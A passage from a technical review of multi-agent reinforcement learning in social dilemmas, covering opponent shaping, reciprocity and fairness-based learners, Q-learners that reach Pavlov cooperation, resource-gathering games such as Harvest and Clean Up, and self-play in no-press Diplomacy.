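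The tournament results are a better test of that, because most entrants had not trained together. DUOS came first of nine in the iterated dilemma with 2.18 per round, ahead of a version of LOLA that estimates its co-player's strategy (1.96), although DUOS earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. Many pairings of shapers went badly for both sides. M-FOS and SHAPER, two earlier methods that learn to shape a co-player over many games, earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 3. In Chicken, where both players get 0 if neither swerves, the same two earned 0.06 and 0.26. Lee and colleagues suggest that these methods learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. A version of M-FOS whose training increasingly paired it with another M-FOS learner came close to full cooperation, which supports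 this suggestion.

DUOS also had the best average over five games among the four methods that played all of them, but it was only fifth in the stag hunt and third in the Coin Game. The rule it discovered in the Coin Game was ordinary policy gradient, with no sign of shaping. DUOS's developers also ran the tournament, rebuilt some of the rival methods, and left out two, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, that they could not reproduce.

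*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a 2026 paper by Marissa Weis and colleagues, belongs to a related line of work in which, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the agents are recurrent networks or sequence models that act on their own history of play. Any adjustment to the co-player then happens inside the network as the history grows, without a separate update rule like the one in DUOS.

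### Building reciprocity in

Lerer and Peysakhovich left the naive learner as it was and changed its co-player. Their approximate Markov tit-for-tat carries the idea of tit-for-tat over to games where no single move counts as cooperating. It takes four steps:

1. Train one pair of agents by self-play on the sum of both players' rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. Train another pair by self-play on each player's own reward, which produces a defecting policy.
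3. During the game, play the cooperative policy, and after each of the partner's moves estimate how much more the partner will earn than if it had followed the cooperative policy too. Keep a running total of these gains.
4. When the total passes a threshold, play the defecting policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, then return to cooperation.

They proved that cooperating is the partner's best response if, from every state, the partner's value for mutual cooperation exceeds its value for mutual defection by more than $1/\gamma$ times its largest gain from a single defection, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They also assume that defecting is the best reply during the punishment. In the iterated dilemma with the payoffs used here, the condition becomes $1/(1-\gamma)>1/\gamma$, or $\gamma>1/2$, which is the familiar threshold for tit-for-tat.

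In the Coin Game, two such agents scored 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two agents trained selfishly. A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating with such an agent than by defecting, but 58 points less by cooperating with a selfishly trained agent than by defecting. The pattern was the same in a version of the video game Pong where the player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2.

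Basing punishment on the partner's gain matters a great deal. Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a grim trigger, which permanently punished any departure from the exact moves of its own cooperative policy. It scored 2 points against a copy of itself in the Coin Game, no better than the defectors, because small, harmless differences in moves set off the punishment.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then used their approximate tit-for-tat agent as a fixed teacher for a new, selfish learner with its own neural network. Paired with an unconditional cooperator, the learner took every coin it could. It learned the same behaviour with a selfish teacher, though more slowly. Paired with approximate tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. The learner still treated its co-player as fixed, which in this experiment it was. They could not repeat the experiment in Pong, where their training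 method was unstable.

### Changing the goal

McAvoy and colleagues changed only what the learner tries to improve, leaving its model of the co-player and its search method as they were. Their fairness-mediated learner mostly tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap between them when they are not. It does not predict how the co-player will learn.

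This learner can lead a selfish partner out of permanent defection, and it also works from random starting strategies. From random starts, most mixed pairs, in which one learner was of this kind and the other was selfish, ended in mutual cooperation, compared with about 6% of selfish pairs. In the dilemma where each player gets 4 from taking turns and 3 from mutual cooperation, the vast majority of mixed pairs learned to take turns.

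Both halves of the goal, total payoff and equality, are necessary. A learner that pursued only the total payoff learned to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that pursued only equality reached equal but low payoffs, and one that combined equality with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish learner. Even with both halves, two fairness-mediated learners can remain stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt, because that outcome is already fair and neither can raise the total alone.

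McAvoy and colleagues studied whether players would adopt a learning rule that sometimes lowers their own payoff. They treated the choice of rule as a game in which rules that earn more become more common. Which rule wins depends on how long the players learn before their results are compared. In the donation game, selfish learning wins if each player has had fewer than about 20 chances to revise its strategy. After about 60 chances, fairness-mediated learning takes over from any starting mix, even if its initial share is only one in a thousand. In between, whichever rule is common enough at the start wins. Selfish learning can survive in the long run in games where selfish pairs already reach an efficient outcome, such as one where both players gain if they do different things but disagree about who should do what.

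Concern for fairness also limits extortion, at least among people. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment where participants played the repeated dilemma against computer programs without knowing that their opponents were programs. Participants earned the most by cooperating in every round, whether the program was generous or extortionate. Their cooperation rate rose from 31.3% to 85.4% against the generous program, but ended at only 33.3% against the extortionate one. A simulated selfish learner comes to cooperate with both.

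### Which omission explains the defection

LOLA is the cleanest of these experiments because Foerster and colleagues added one term to the update and kept the game, the discount factor and the form of the strategies the same. Average payoffs rose from −1.98 to −1.06. In this setting, ignoring one's influence on the co-player's learning is enough to explain why most naive pairs defect. Competitive gradient descent shows that a learner can fully account for the fact that its co-player is learning and still defect.

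Restoring the influence term does not always prevent mutual defection. It fails when the assumed step is small and often fails when a neural network represents the strategy, and shapers that have trained only on naive learners do poorly with one another. Learners can also avoid mutual defection without the term. The selfish learner that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained against approximate tit-for-tat did not have it, nor did either player in McAvoy and colleagues' mixed pairs.

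In each successful remedy for the iterated dilemma, at least one player comes to reward cooperation strongly enough that cooperating is the other's best response, and keeps doing so as the other learns. LOLA players adopt this strategy because reciprocity makes the co-player's next learning step more favourable to them. In approximate tit-for-tat, the designers build the strategy in and hold it fixed, while the fairness-mediated learner finds it in pursuit of a different goal. A few selfish pairs reach it by luck, without any remedy.

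## Q-learners that reach cooperation

LOLA, approximate tit-for-tat and fairness-mediated learning each give at least one player a reason or an instruction to reward cooperation, but Q-learning gives neither player one. Each Q-learner tries to maximize only its own payoff and treats its co-player as part of a fixed environment. Even so, two Q-learners can start by always defecting and end up cooperating in every round. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that naive learning must end in mutual defection.

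### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner with a one-round memory keeps a table of eight estimates, one for each of its two moves after each of the four outcomes. The entry $Q(DD,C)$, for example, estimates the total discounted payoff from cooperating after mutual defection and then always choosing the move with the higher estimate. After each round, the learner corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

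$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the previous outcome, $a$ the learner's move, $r$ its payoff and $s'$ the new outcome. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate, so with $\alpha=0.1$ it moves a tenth of the way. The other seven entries do not change.

The usual rule for choosing moves is $\epsilon$-greedy. The learner takes the move it estimates to be better with probability $1-\epsilon$ and explores the other with probability $\epsilon$. Without exploration, it might never discover that it has underrated a move.

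A co-player with a fixed memory-one strategy is a fixed environment, so Q-learning finds a best response to it if it tries every move often enough and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee no longer applies when the co-player is also learning.

### Early experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners against both kinds of co-player. Barto (1996), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, describes the experiments in detail. The experiments used the standard payoffs divided by ten: 0.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.3 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

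Against tit-for-tat, the best response with these payoffs is to always defect if the discount factor is below 1/4, to alternate between defecting and cooperating if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate if it is above 2/3. Sandholm and Crites tried 19 discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95 and ran 100 games of 100,000 rounds at each. A learner with a lookup table found the best response in every game.

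The learners then played each other for 300,000 rounds at a discount factor of 0.95, again with 100 games per pairing, and were judged by the last 100 rounds. At first they chose almost at random, then gradually favoured the move with the higher estimate. Under the standard schedule, they stopped exploring after about 6,200 rounds. Some stored their estimates in a table and others in recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from the whole game.

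| Pair | Cooperation | Division of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables | Highest total payoff of the three pairings | Sometimes unequal |
| Two networks | Little | Equal |
| Table and network | Little | Equal, or unequal in the table's favour |

The unequal games between table learners typically ran in loops, such as mutual cooperation in one round and one player defecting alone in the next. In that loop, the exploited player averages 0.15 and the other 0.4. Their total of 0.55 is close to the 0.6 of full cooperation and far above the 0.2 of mutual defection. Even the exploited player does better than under mutual defection. Barto concludes that clear cooperation seldom emerged, but the learners did not end up always defecting.

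Learners cooperated more when they reduced exploration more slowly and so explored for longer. A learner that remembered more rounds than its co-player did slightly better, but pairs cooperated most when both remembered only one round. When neither player explored, their random starting estimates determined the outcome, and they often cooperated. A player that explored could exploit one that didn't.

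The payoffs may also have made cooperation harder to sustain. Defecting once against a Pavlov player gains 0.2 immediately and loses 0.2 in the next round, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. With Pavlov ruled out, grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy left that can form an equilibrium when players occasionally explore, and under grim trigger a single exploratory defection ends cooperation.

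### From always defect to Pavlov

A proof that Q-learners can leave mutual defection came from Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their two players share one table, which each reads from its own point of view, with its own last move first. Payoffs depend on a number $g$ between 1 and 2 that measures the incentive to cooperate:

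| | Co-player: C | Co-player: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player: C | $2g$ | $g$ |
| Player: D | $2+g$ | $2$ |

This is a donation game in which a cooperator gives up $2-g$ and the co-player gains $g$. At $g=1.8$, the value in their main experiments, each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the cooperator earns 1.8. The co-player therefore gains nine times what the cooperator gives up (1.8 against 0.2), compared with twice as much in the payoff table that most of the gradient experiments used.

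With little exploration, only three policies are symmetric fixed points, meaning that the estimates they produce recommend the same policy again. They are always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Pavlov qualifies only if

$$\gamma>\frac{T-R}{R-P},$$

which is 0.125 in this game.

The proof starts from a table that recommends defecting after every outcome, with mutual defection as the last outcome, and first assumes no exploration. At a discount factor of 0.6, permanent defection is worth $2/0.4=5$ and permanent cooperation $3.6/0.4=9$. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth $(2+0.6\times3.6)/(1-0.36)=6.5$. The conditions on the starting values are then

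$$5<Q(DD,C)<6.5<Q(CC,C)<9,\qquad Q(DD,D)<Q(CC,C).$$

Bertrand and colleagues call such values optimistic. Cooperating once against a permanent defector is actually worth 4.8, which is 1.8 now plus 3, the discounted value of the 5 available from the next round on. Both cooperative entries start above 4.8.

Take $Q(DD,C)=6$, $Q(DD,D)=7$, $Q(CC,C)=8$ and $Q(CC,D)=8.5$, with a step size of 0.1. Learning then passes through three phases:

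| Rounds | What both players do | How the estimates change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect | $Q(DD,D)$ falls from 7 to just below 6 |
| 18–21 | Cooperate, defect, cooperate, defect | $Q(DD,C)$ rises from 6 to 6.50; $Q(CC,D)$ falls from 8.5 to 7.99 |
| From 22 | Cooperate | $Q(CC,C)$ rises from 8 towards 9 |

In the first phase, the players' estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 5, while their estimate for cooperating stays at 6 because neither player tries it. Once the estimate for defecting falls below 6, both players cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, a policy called lose-shift, so they alternate between the two outcomes. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until it drops below 8. From then on they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, which is the policy called Pavlov.

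Each step depends on the starting values. If $Q(DD,C)$ began at 4.9, the players would defect forever. If $Q(CC,C)$ began at 6 instead of 8, they would keep alternating, for an average of 2.8 per round.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining suitable values by first training the table with $\epsilon=1/2$, which makes every move a coin toss. In this game, that gives estimates of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating after every outcome. The estimate for cooperating is above the limit of 6.5 for $Q(DD,C)$, but the same updates still reach Pavlov in nine rounds, which shows that the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

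### Exploration, step size and neural networks

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore. If both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are small enough, the players reach Pavlov or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\alpha$. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves are likely in that time and how far each can shift an estimate, so that they don't disrupt the sequence. In the example above, two players with $\epsilon=0.01$ would have about a 66% chance of completing all 21 rounds without an exploratory move, compared with about 1% for $\epsilon=0.1$.

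The theorem is about reaching a cooperative policy and does not guarantee that the players keep following it. Its definition of "cooperative" also includes lose-shift, although players who follow lose-shift defect in half the rounds.

In simulations with optimistic starting values, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 games of 2,000 rounds for each combination of step size and exploration rate. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and at $\epsilon=0.2$ no pair cooperated. They attribute this to Pavlov no longer being a stable point at that rate, but under the condition in their appendix, it remains stable up to about $\epsilon=0.26$ for these payoffs. A likelier cause is the disruption from exploration, since at $\epsilon=0.2$ exactly one player departs from the recommended move in 32% of rounds.

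The learner was also tested with a small neural network in place of the table, making it a deep Q-network. It first played a random co-player and learned to always defect. It then played itself at a discount factor of 0.8, while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. On average across the five runs, the network came to cooperate after nearly every outcome. After about 6,000 training iterations, it began to defect again after rounds in which only it had cooperated. This completed the Pavlov policy, which the table had also reached, by a different route.

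### What the shared table leaves out

Gradient learners that start with a policy of always defecting never leave it, because cooperating more with a permanent defector always lowers their payoff. A Q-learner compares its stored estimates for the two actions, one of which may be old, rather than evaluating the effect of cooperating more. It can therefore switch to cooperation simply because its estimate for defecting has fallen below its untested estimate for cooperating.

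However, old estimates alone would not sustain cooperation. If only one player switched in round 18, it would earn 1.8 instead of 3.6. If it correctly valued the defection that followed at 5, its estimate for cooperating would drop from 6 to 5.88, below its estimate for defecting, and it would go back to defecting. With a shared table, both players switch in the same round, so their first trial of cooperation succeeds.

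In self-play, a Q-learner records the payoffs that followed its move, and if the other copy changed its move at the same time, those payoffs include the benefit of that change. Self-play does not have this effect on a gradient learner, which treats the other copy as fixed.

One objection is that this assumes away the hardest part of cooperating, which is starting without knowing whether the other player will too. In the worked example, the players never receive the payoffs for cooperating alone (1.8) or defecting alone (3.8), because without exploration they always make the same move. But the game is a dilemma only because of those payoffs. If defecting alone paid 5.3, every round of the example would be the same, even though Pavlov would no longer be an equilibrium at any discount factor.

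The lose-shift phase also depends on players rarely testing the alternative. Cooperating after mutual defection is worth 7.5 to a player when both follow lose-shift in the long run, but defecting alone at that point would be worth 7.7, so a player that tested it often enough would learn to defect there.

Pavlov would pass such a test at the original payoffs, since defecting alone after mutual cooperation is worth 8.24 and cooperating is worth 9. But the players did not learn to punish defection. They defect after a one-sided round because the table's initial values favored defection after every outcome, and without exploration the entries for one-sided rounds never change.

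Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on self-play. The result for exploring learners only partly answers this objection. The two players explore independently and sometimes make different moves, but the proof requires such moves to be too rare to matter.

### Learners with separate tables

Better evidence comes from learners with separate Q-tables. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two such learners with a one-round memory. Cooperation depended on weighting future payoffs heavily, exploring little and using a small step size. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the players in this setting move between several strategies but mostly play Pavlov. Learners can therefore cooperate without sharing a table, although no proof yet covers learners with separate tables.

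The title of Barfuss and Meylahn's paper names random fluctuations in learning as a cause of cooperation, and the game with $g=1.8$ shows how they could help. Suppose two separate learners have settled into defection with accurate estimates, 5 for defecting after mutual defection and 4.8 for cooperating. If both happen to cooperate while exploring in the same round, each earns 3.6 and moves its estimate for cooperating toward $3.6+0.6\times5=6.6$. Each learner's estimate rises by $1.8\alpha$, which lifts it above 5 if $\alpha$ is more than 1/9. Both learners then start to prefer cooperating after mutual defection at the same time, because the same round updated both tables.

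In any donation game, the step size needed for a single coincidence to have this effect is the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. This ratio is 1/9 here and 1/2 with the payoffs used in the gradient experiments. Averaging over many rounds would remove the effect, because most attempts at cooperation meet a defector.

Such coincidences are rare. At $\epsilon=0.01$, both players explore in the same round about once in 10,000 rounds, and the lose-shift policy that follows is unstable. Smaller steps require several coincidences close together, which seems to conflict with the finding that a small step size favours cooperation. Small steps may help by protecting cooperation once it exists, because a stray defection then lowers the other player's estimates only slightly. The effect of step size may also differ in other learners. In Sandholm and Crites's experiments, raising it from 0.2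 to 1 increased cooperation between recurrent networks.

### Cooperation without memory

Pavlov and grim trigger sustain cooperation by making a player worse off after it defects. Q-learners can also cooperate for much of the time when they remember nothing and so cannot punish. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analysed this case in 2022 with an equation that replaces individual rounds with averages. Bertrand and colleagues give it in this form:

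$$\dot Q_a=p(a)\big(\bar r_a+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{a'}-Q_a\big).$$

The learner has one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. The estimate for move $a$ changes at rate $\dot Q_a$, the learner chooses that move with probability $p(a)$, and the move's average payoff is $\bar r_a$.

There is always a resting point where the estimate for defecting is higher, but never one where the estimate for cooperating is higher. Depending on $g$ and $\epsilon$, there can also be a resting point where the two estimates are equal and the players partly cooperate.

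The factor $p(a)$ explains how. Take $g=1.8$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and suppose both players favour cooperating. Cooperating earns an average of 3.42 and defecting earns 3.62. The players defect only occasionally, so their estimate for defecting rises slowly, but it eventually overtakes their estimate for cooperating and both begin to favour defection. Defecting now earns an average of only 2.18. Because the players defect 90% of the time, they quickly lower their estimate for it. They rarely update their estimate for cooperating, so it stays high, and they soon return to cooperating.

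Solving the equation for two players with equal estimates shows that they cooperate in about 89% of rounds at this resting point. Players fully committed to cooperation would cooperate in 90%, because they explore 10% of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling, because the players' estimates come to rise and fall together. Bertrand and colleagues describe the partial cooperation as an artefact of the players' lack of memory. This cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game, because either player would earn more by always defecting.

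Coupling requires each learner to update only its estimate for the move it just made. If a learner also updated its estimate for the other move, using what that move would have earned in the same round, defecting would beat cooperating by 0.2 every time. Multiplicative weights updates both moves this way, and it defects in the one-shot dilemma.

Another approach is to find the stochastically stable outcomes, where the players still spend a positive share of their time as the exploration rate approaches zero. Exploratory moves occasionally shift learners from one outcome they had settled on to another, and in the long run they are found at the outcomes that take the most such moves to leave. Arthur Dolgopolov used this idea in 2024 to analyse a class of learners that includes Q-learning without memory, and derived a formula for whether they learn to cooperate or defect, given the step size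 and the payoffs.

With a larger step size, one stray defection lowers the victim's estimate for cooperating by more. In the example with $g=1.8$, the drop is $1.8\alpha$, which is 0.18 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.9 at 0.5. The larger drop is more likely to take the estimate below the one for defecting, and the victim then starts to defect as well.

### What decides between defection and cooperation

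A Q-learner's choice depends on which rounds its estimates come from. If it has mostly cooperated when the co-player did and defected when the co-player did, it in effect compares 3.6 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection, and it cooperates. If the players' moves often differ, the estimates reflect that defecting earns more against either move, and a player keeps cooperating only if it expects punishment later. Little exploration, similar starting values and a shared Q-table keep the players' moves aligned. Gradient learners and no-regret learners such as multiplicative weights don't benefit from this alignment, because they evaluate each change in their own play as if the co-player's play stayed the same.

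Exploration can therefore help or hinder cooperation. Early exploration can leave learners with favourable estimates for cooperating, as Bertrand and colleagues' random training does, and a longer exploratory period helped Sandholm and Crites's learners cooperate. If exploration continues at a high rate, it exposes cooperators to defection and teaches both players that defecting against a cooperator earns a higher reward. The best schedule for cooperation in these experiments starts with a lot of exploration and ends with very little.

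Cooperation also depends on the payoffs and the players' patience, which determine whether a cooperative policy is an equilibrium at all. These factors complicate comparisons with gradient learners. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, where about 6% of selfish pairs reached cooperation, the benefit was twice the cost, and Pavlov is not an equilibrium at that ratio. In Bertrand and colleagues' main experiments, the benefit was nine times the cost. Some of the difference between the two kinds of learner may therefore come from the game. A fair test would run both on the same payoffs, with separate players and the same starting policies.

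## Neural networks in larger games: resource gathering and Diplomacy

Apart from the Coin Game, the games so far have let a player cooperate or defect in a single move. In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes a long series of actions that a learner must discover and carry out well. Researchers have trained neural networks in many games of this kind since 2017. Independent learners still do badly in most of them, but the results depend on how hard each behaviour is to learn as well as on the incentives.

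### Gathering and Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two such games, each for two learners on a grid. In Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam. Hitting the other player twice removes it for a set time, which earns nothing directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close.

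Each player learned with its own small deep Q-network (two hidden layers of 32 units) and treated the other player as part of the environment. The network chose each move from the current view alone, so a player had no record of whether the other had shot at it earlier and little basis for reciprocity.

The rules of such a game don't reveal whether it is a social dilemma, because payoffs depend on whole policies. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured them. They took peaceful policies from learners trained where apples were plentiful and removal was brief, and aggressive policies from learners trained where apples were scarce and removal was long. Matching these policies against each other gave average scores for $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. The game counts as a sequential social dilemma if

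$$R>P,\quad R>S,\quad 2R>T+S,\quad\text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S.$$

Greed means $T>R$, and fear means $P>S$. The prisoner's dilemma has both, but a game with just one can also count as a social dilemma. The stag hunt, for example, has only fear. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified were prisoner's dilemmas. They involved fear because two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

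How often the learners defected depended on the game's settings. After 40 million training steps, players in Gathering shot at each other often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful and removal was brief. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture distance was wider. But when aggression in Gathering changed late in training, it almost always rose.

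Changing the learners instead of the environment also changed the outcome:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Gives future rewards more weight | More shooting | More lone hunting |
| Learns from a larger store of past experience | Less shooting | More joint hunting |
| Has a larger network | More shooting | More joint hunting |

Patience makes agents more aggressive in Gathering, the reverse of what the folk theorem might suggest. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. In Gathering, shooting takes time now but lets the agent harvest undisturbed later. At the default discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 78% of an apple now, compared with 7% at a factor of 0.9.

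Network size matters because the two games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. In the apple-gathering game, hitting a moving player is harder than picking apples, while in the hunting game, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. According to DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, agents with larger networks shot more often however scarce the apples were. A payoff table can't be used to predict this difference between the games, since both can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

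### More players and shared resources

Later work moved to larger groups. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides the games into public goods dilemmas, where somebody must give something up to provide what everyone uses, and commons dilemmas, where everyone draws on a resource that overuse destroys. The standard public goods example is Clean Up, in which apples grow only if players spend time cleaning a river. The standard commons example is Harvest, in which apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby and never regrow in a patch that players have stripped.

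*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured payoffs in a two-player Harvest. Restrained players earned about 0.3 per step each, while players who stunned each other and stripped the trees earned about 0.06. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which agents first explored, then overharvested until returns collapsed, and finally learned to remove each other with a beam. The apples recovered because fewer players were left to eat them, so a recovery may not mean that agents have learned restraint.

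Many of these games belong to Melting Pot, a test suite that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the second version, which includes Clean Up, the Coin Game and several forms of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents train in one environment and then play alongside pre-trained agents. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a contest based on the suite scored entrants by their own average return, scaled so that 0 matched the worst baseline and 1 the best. An agent could therefore earn a high score by exploiting generous co-players instead of cooperating.

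For the question of what selfish learners do among themselves, returns during training are more direct evidence. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot, in a form that trains at least 50 times faster. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and varied how much each agent valued a reward to another agent relative to a reward to itself. A ratio of 0 makes an agent selfish, and a ratio of 1 gives all agents the same goal. These are the average returns in six of the games:

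| Game | Selfish (ratio 0) | Ratio 0.5 | Shared goal (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open layout | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement (tokens gain value when given away) | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Coop Mining (gold needs several miners, iron only one) | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Mushrooms (some kinds reward other players) | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 |

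Selfish learners did worst in every game, so the matrix-game result largely holds in these larger games. They fell furthest behind in Clean Up, where they earned nothing. In the last three games, they earned more than half of the best return, though some of that return doesn't require cooperation, since any player can mine iron alone.

In some of Guo and colleagues' training runs, all the agents shared one network, and selfish rewards still often led to low returns. As in the matrix games, self-play does not remove the dilemma for a gradient learner.

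The reasons for defecting differ between games. Guo and colleagues mixed policies trained on shared rewards with policies trained on selfish rewards and compared how much reward each kind received. In Harvest, an agent received more by showing restraint if all the others did, and more by defecting if some of them defected. Selfish learners there face a choice between equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and once enough agents were cleaning, an agent did better by leaving the work to them. These comparisons cover only the policies that training produced. The Harvest defectors had learned to strip whole patches, so a subtler defector that takes slightly more than its share and lets the trees recover might still do better than a restrained agent.

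Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also found that selfish learners with separate networks fail to cooperate. They trained PPO agents in Clean Up, Harvest and a simpler game called Escape Room. In the five-player version of Escape Room, anyone standing at the door earns 10 points if three players pull a lever at the same moment, but each player who pulls it loses 1 point. The best total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, and they rarely cleaned the river in Clean Up.

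With more than two players, a high total can also leave some of them with little. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents in Clean Up for the others' gains, five agents collected 1,530 apples, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequality-averse agents collected about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the work almost equally. They estimated how well the others were doing by imagining themselves in the others' place. In Harvest, inequality-averse agents that saw the others' actual rewards did far worse than selfish ones. Some nearly stopped harvesting and others fired at each other, with each hit subtracting 50 points, and the average total fell to −1,935.

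### Poor results without selfishness

Defection is an explicit choice in a matrix game, but in a game with thousands of steps, agents can earn as little as defectors because they have not learned to play well.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) trained Q-learners in a ten-player version of Clean Up where each cleaning shot loses the player 1 point, and gave them extra rewards meant to encourage cooperation. The group still averaged −0.16 points per step. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned averaged 0.10, while the best programs written by a language model reached 2.75. Gallego attributes the Q-learners' low score to difficulty connecting the points they lose by cleaning with the apples that grow later. The Q-learners also scored lower than the simple program in Gathering, averaging 0.77 points per step compared with 1.29.

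Guo and colleagues' results in Clean Up point the same way. Agents with a fully shared goal have no conflict of interest, so selfishness can't explain why they earned 970 when agents at a ratio of 0.5 earned 1,780. If every agent receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own cleaning contributed, and it may do nothing and still be rewarded. (*OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes a related confusion among language-model agents, which tend to credit their own harvesting for apples that the team's cleaning made possible.)

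Lack of exploration can also make well-meaning agents look selfish. In Escape Room, some of Mohamed and colleagues' agents cared about the others but had never reached an open door. They had not learned that the door was worth 10 points, so they had not learned that pulling the lever would help the others. Adding an estimate of the others' future prospects got cooperation started.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a small network in Gathering may seem peaceful only because it hasn't learned to aim.

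Training the same learner on a shared reward helps to separate these explanations. If it does well with a shared reward but badly with its own, as in Harvest, selfish incentives are the likely cause. If it does badly with both, the cause is probably difficulty with exploration, assigning credit to past actions or coordination. The comparison is imperfect because sharing rewards also changes how hard the game is to learn.

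### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy shows another way that self-play can fail. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All seven write their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the no-press version, which most of the research uses, the players can't talk to each other.

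If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives a player with $C_i$ centres a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

The seven players' scores always add up to 1, so no outcome is worse than another for the group as a whole, and the seven together can't be in a social dilemma. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) still presents the game as a benchmark for sequential social dilemmas because it relies on trust and coordination. Smaller groups can gain by working together at the expense of the others, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply, despite the fixed total.

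Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so a neural network first proposes a short list. A step based on double oracle, which PSRO also builds on, adds promising alternatives. DORA then uses a no-regret method to approximate an equilibrium among the listed orders, and another network estimates the value of each resulting position. Training adjusts both networks to match the result.

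DORA's first test was a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still far from an equilibrium strategy, since an opponent trained to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

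In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. An equal share for each player would be 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, is an earlier agent that learned from human games and searches one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
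| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The match between two runs of DORA is the most informative. Both runs used the same method, but each did badly among copies of the other, so a difference in general skill can't explain both results. More likely, each run settled on its own conventions, such as which of two allies attacks and which supports. Either choice works if both players expect it, but if they expect different choices, they waste their orders.

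DORA's strategies work well with copies of themselves but badly with players who have learned different strategies. This can't happen with equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, because they are interchangeable. The failure also differs from the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where naive learners' strategies are compatible but bad for both players.

### Staying close to human play

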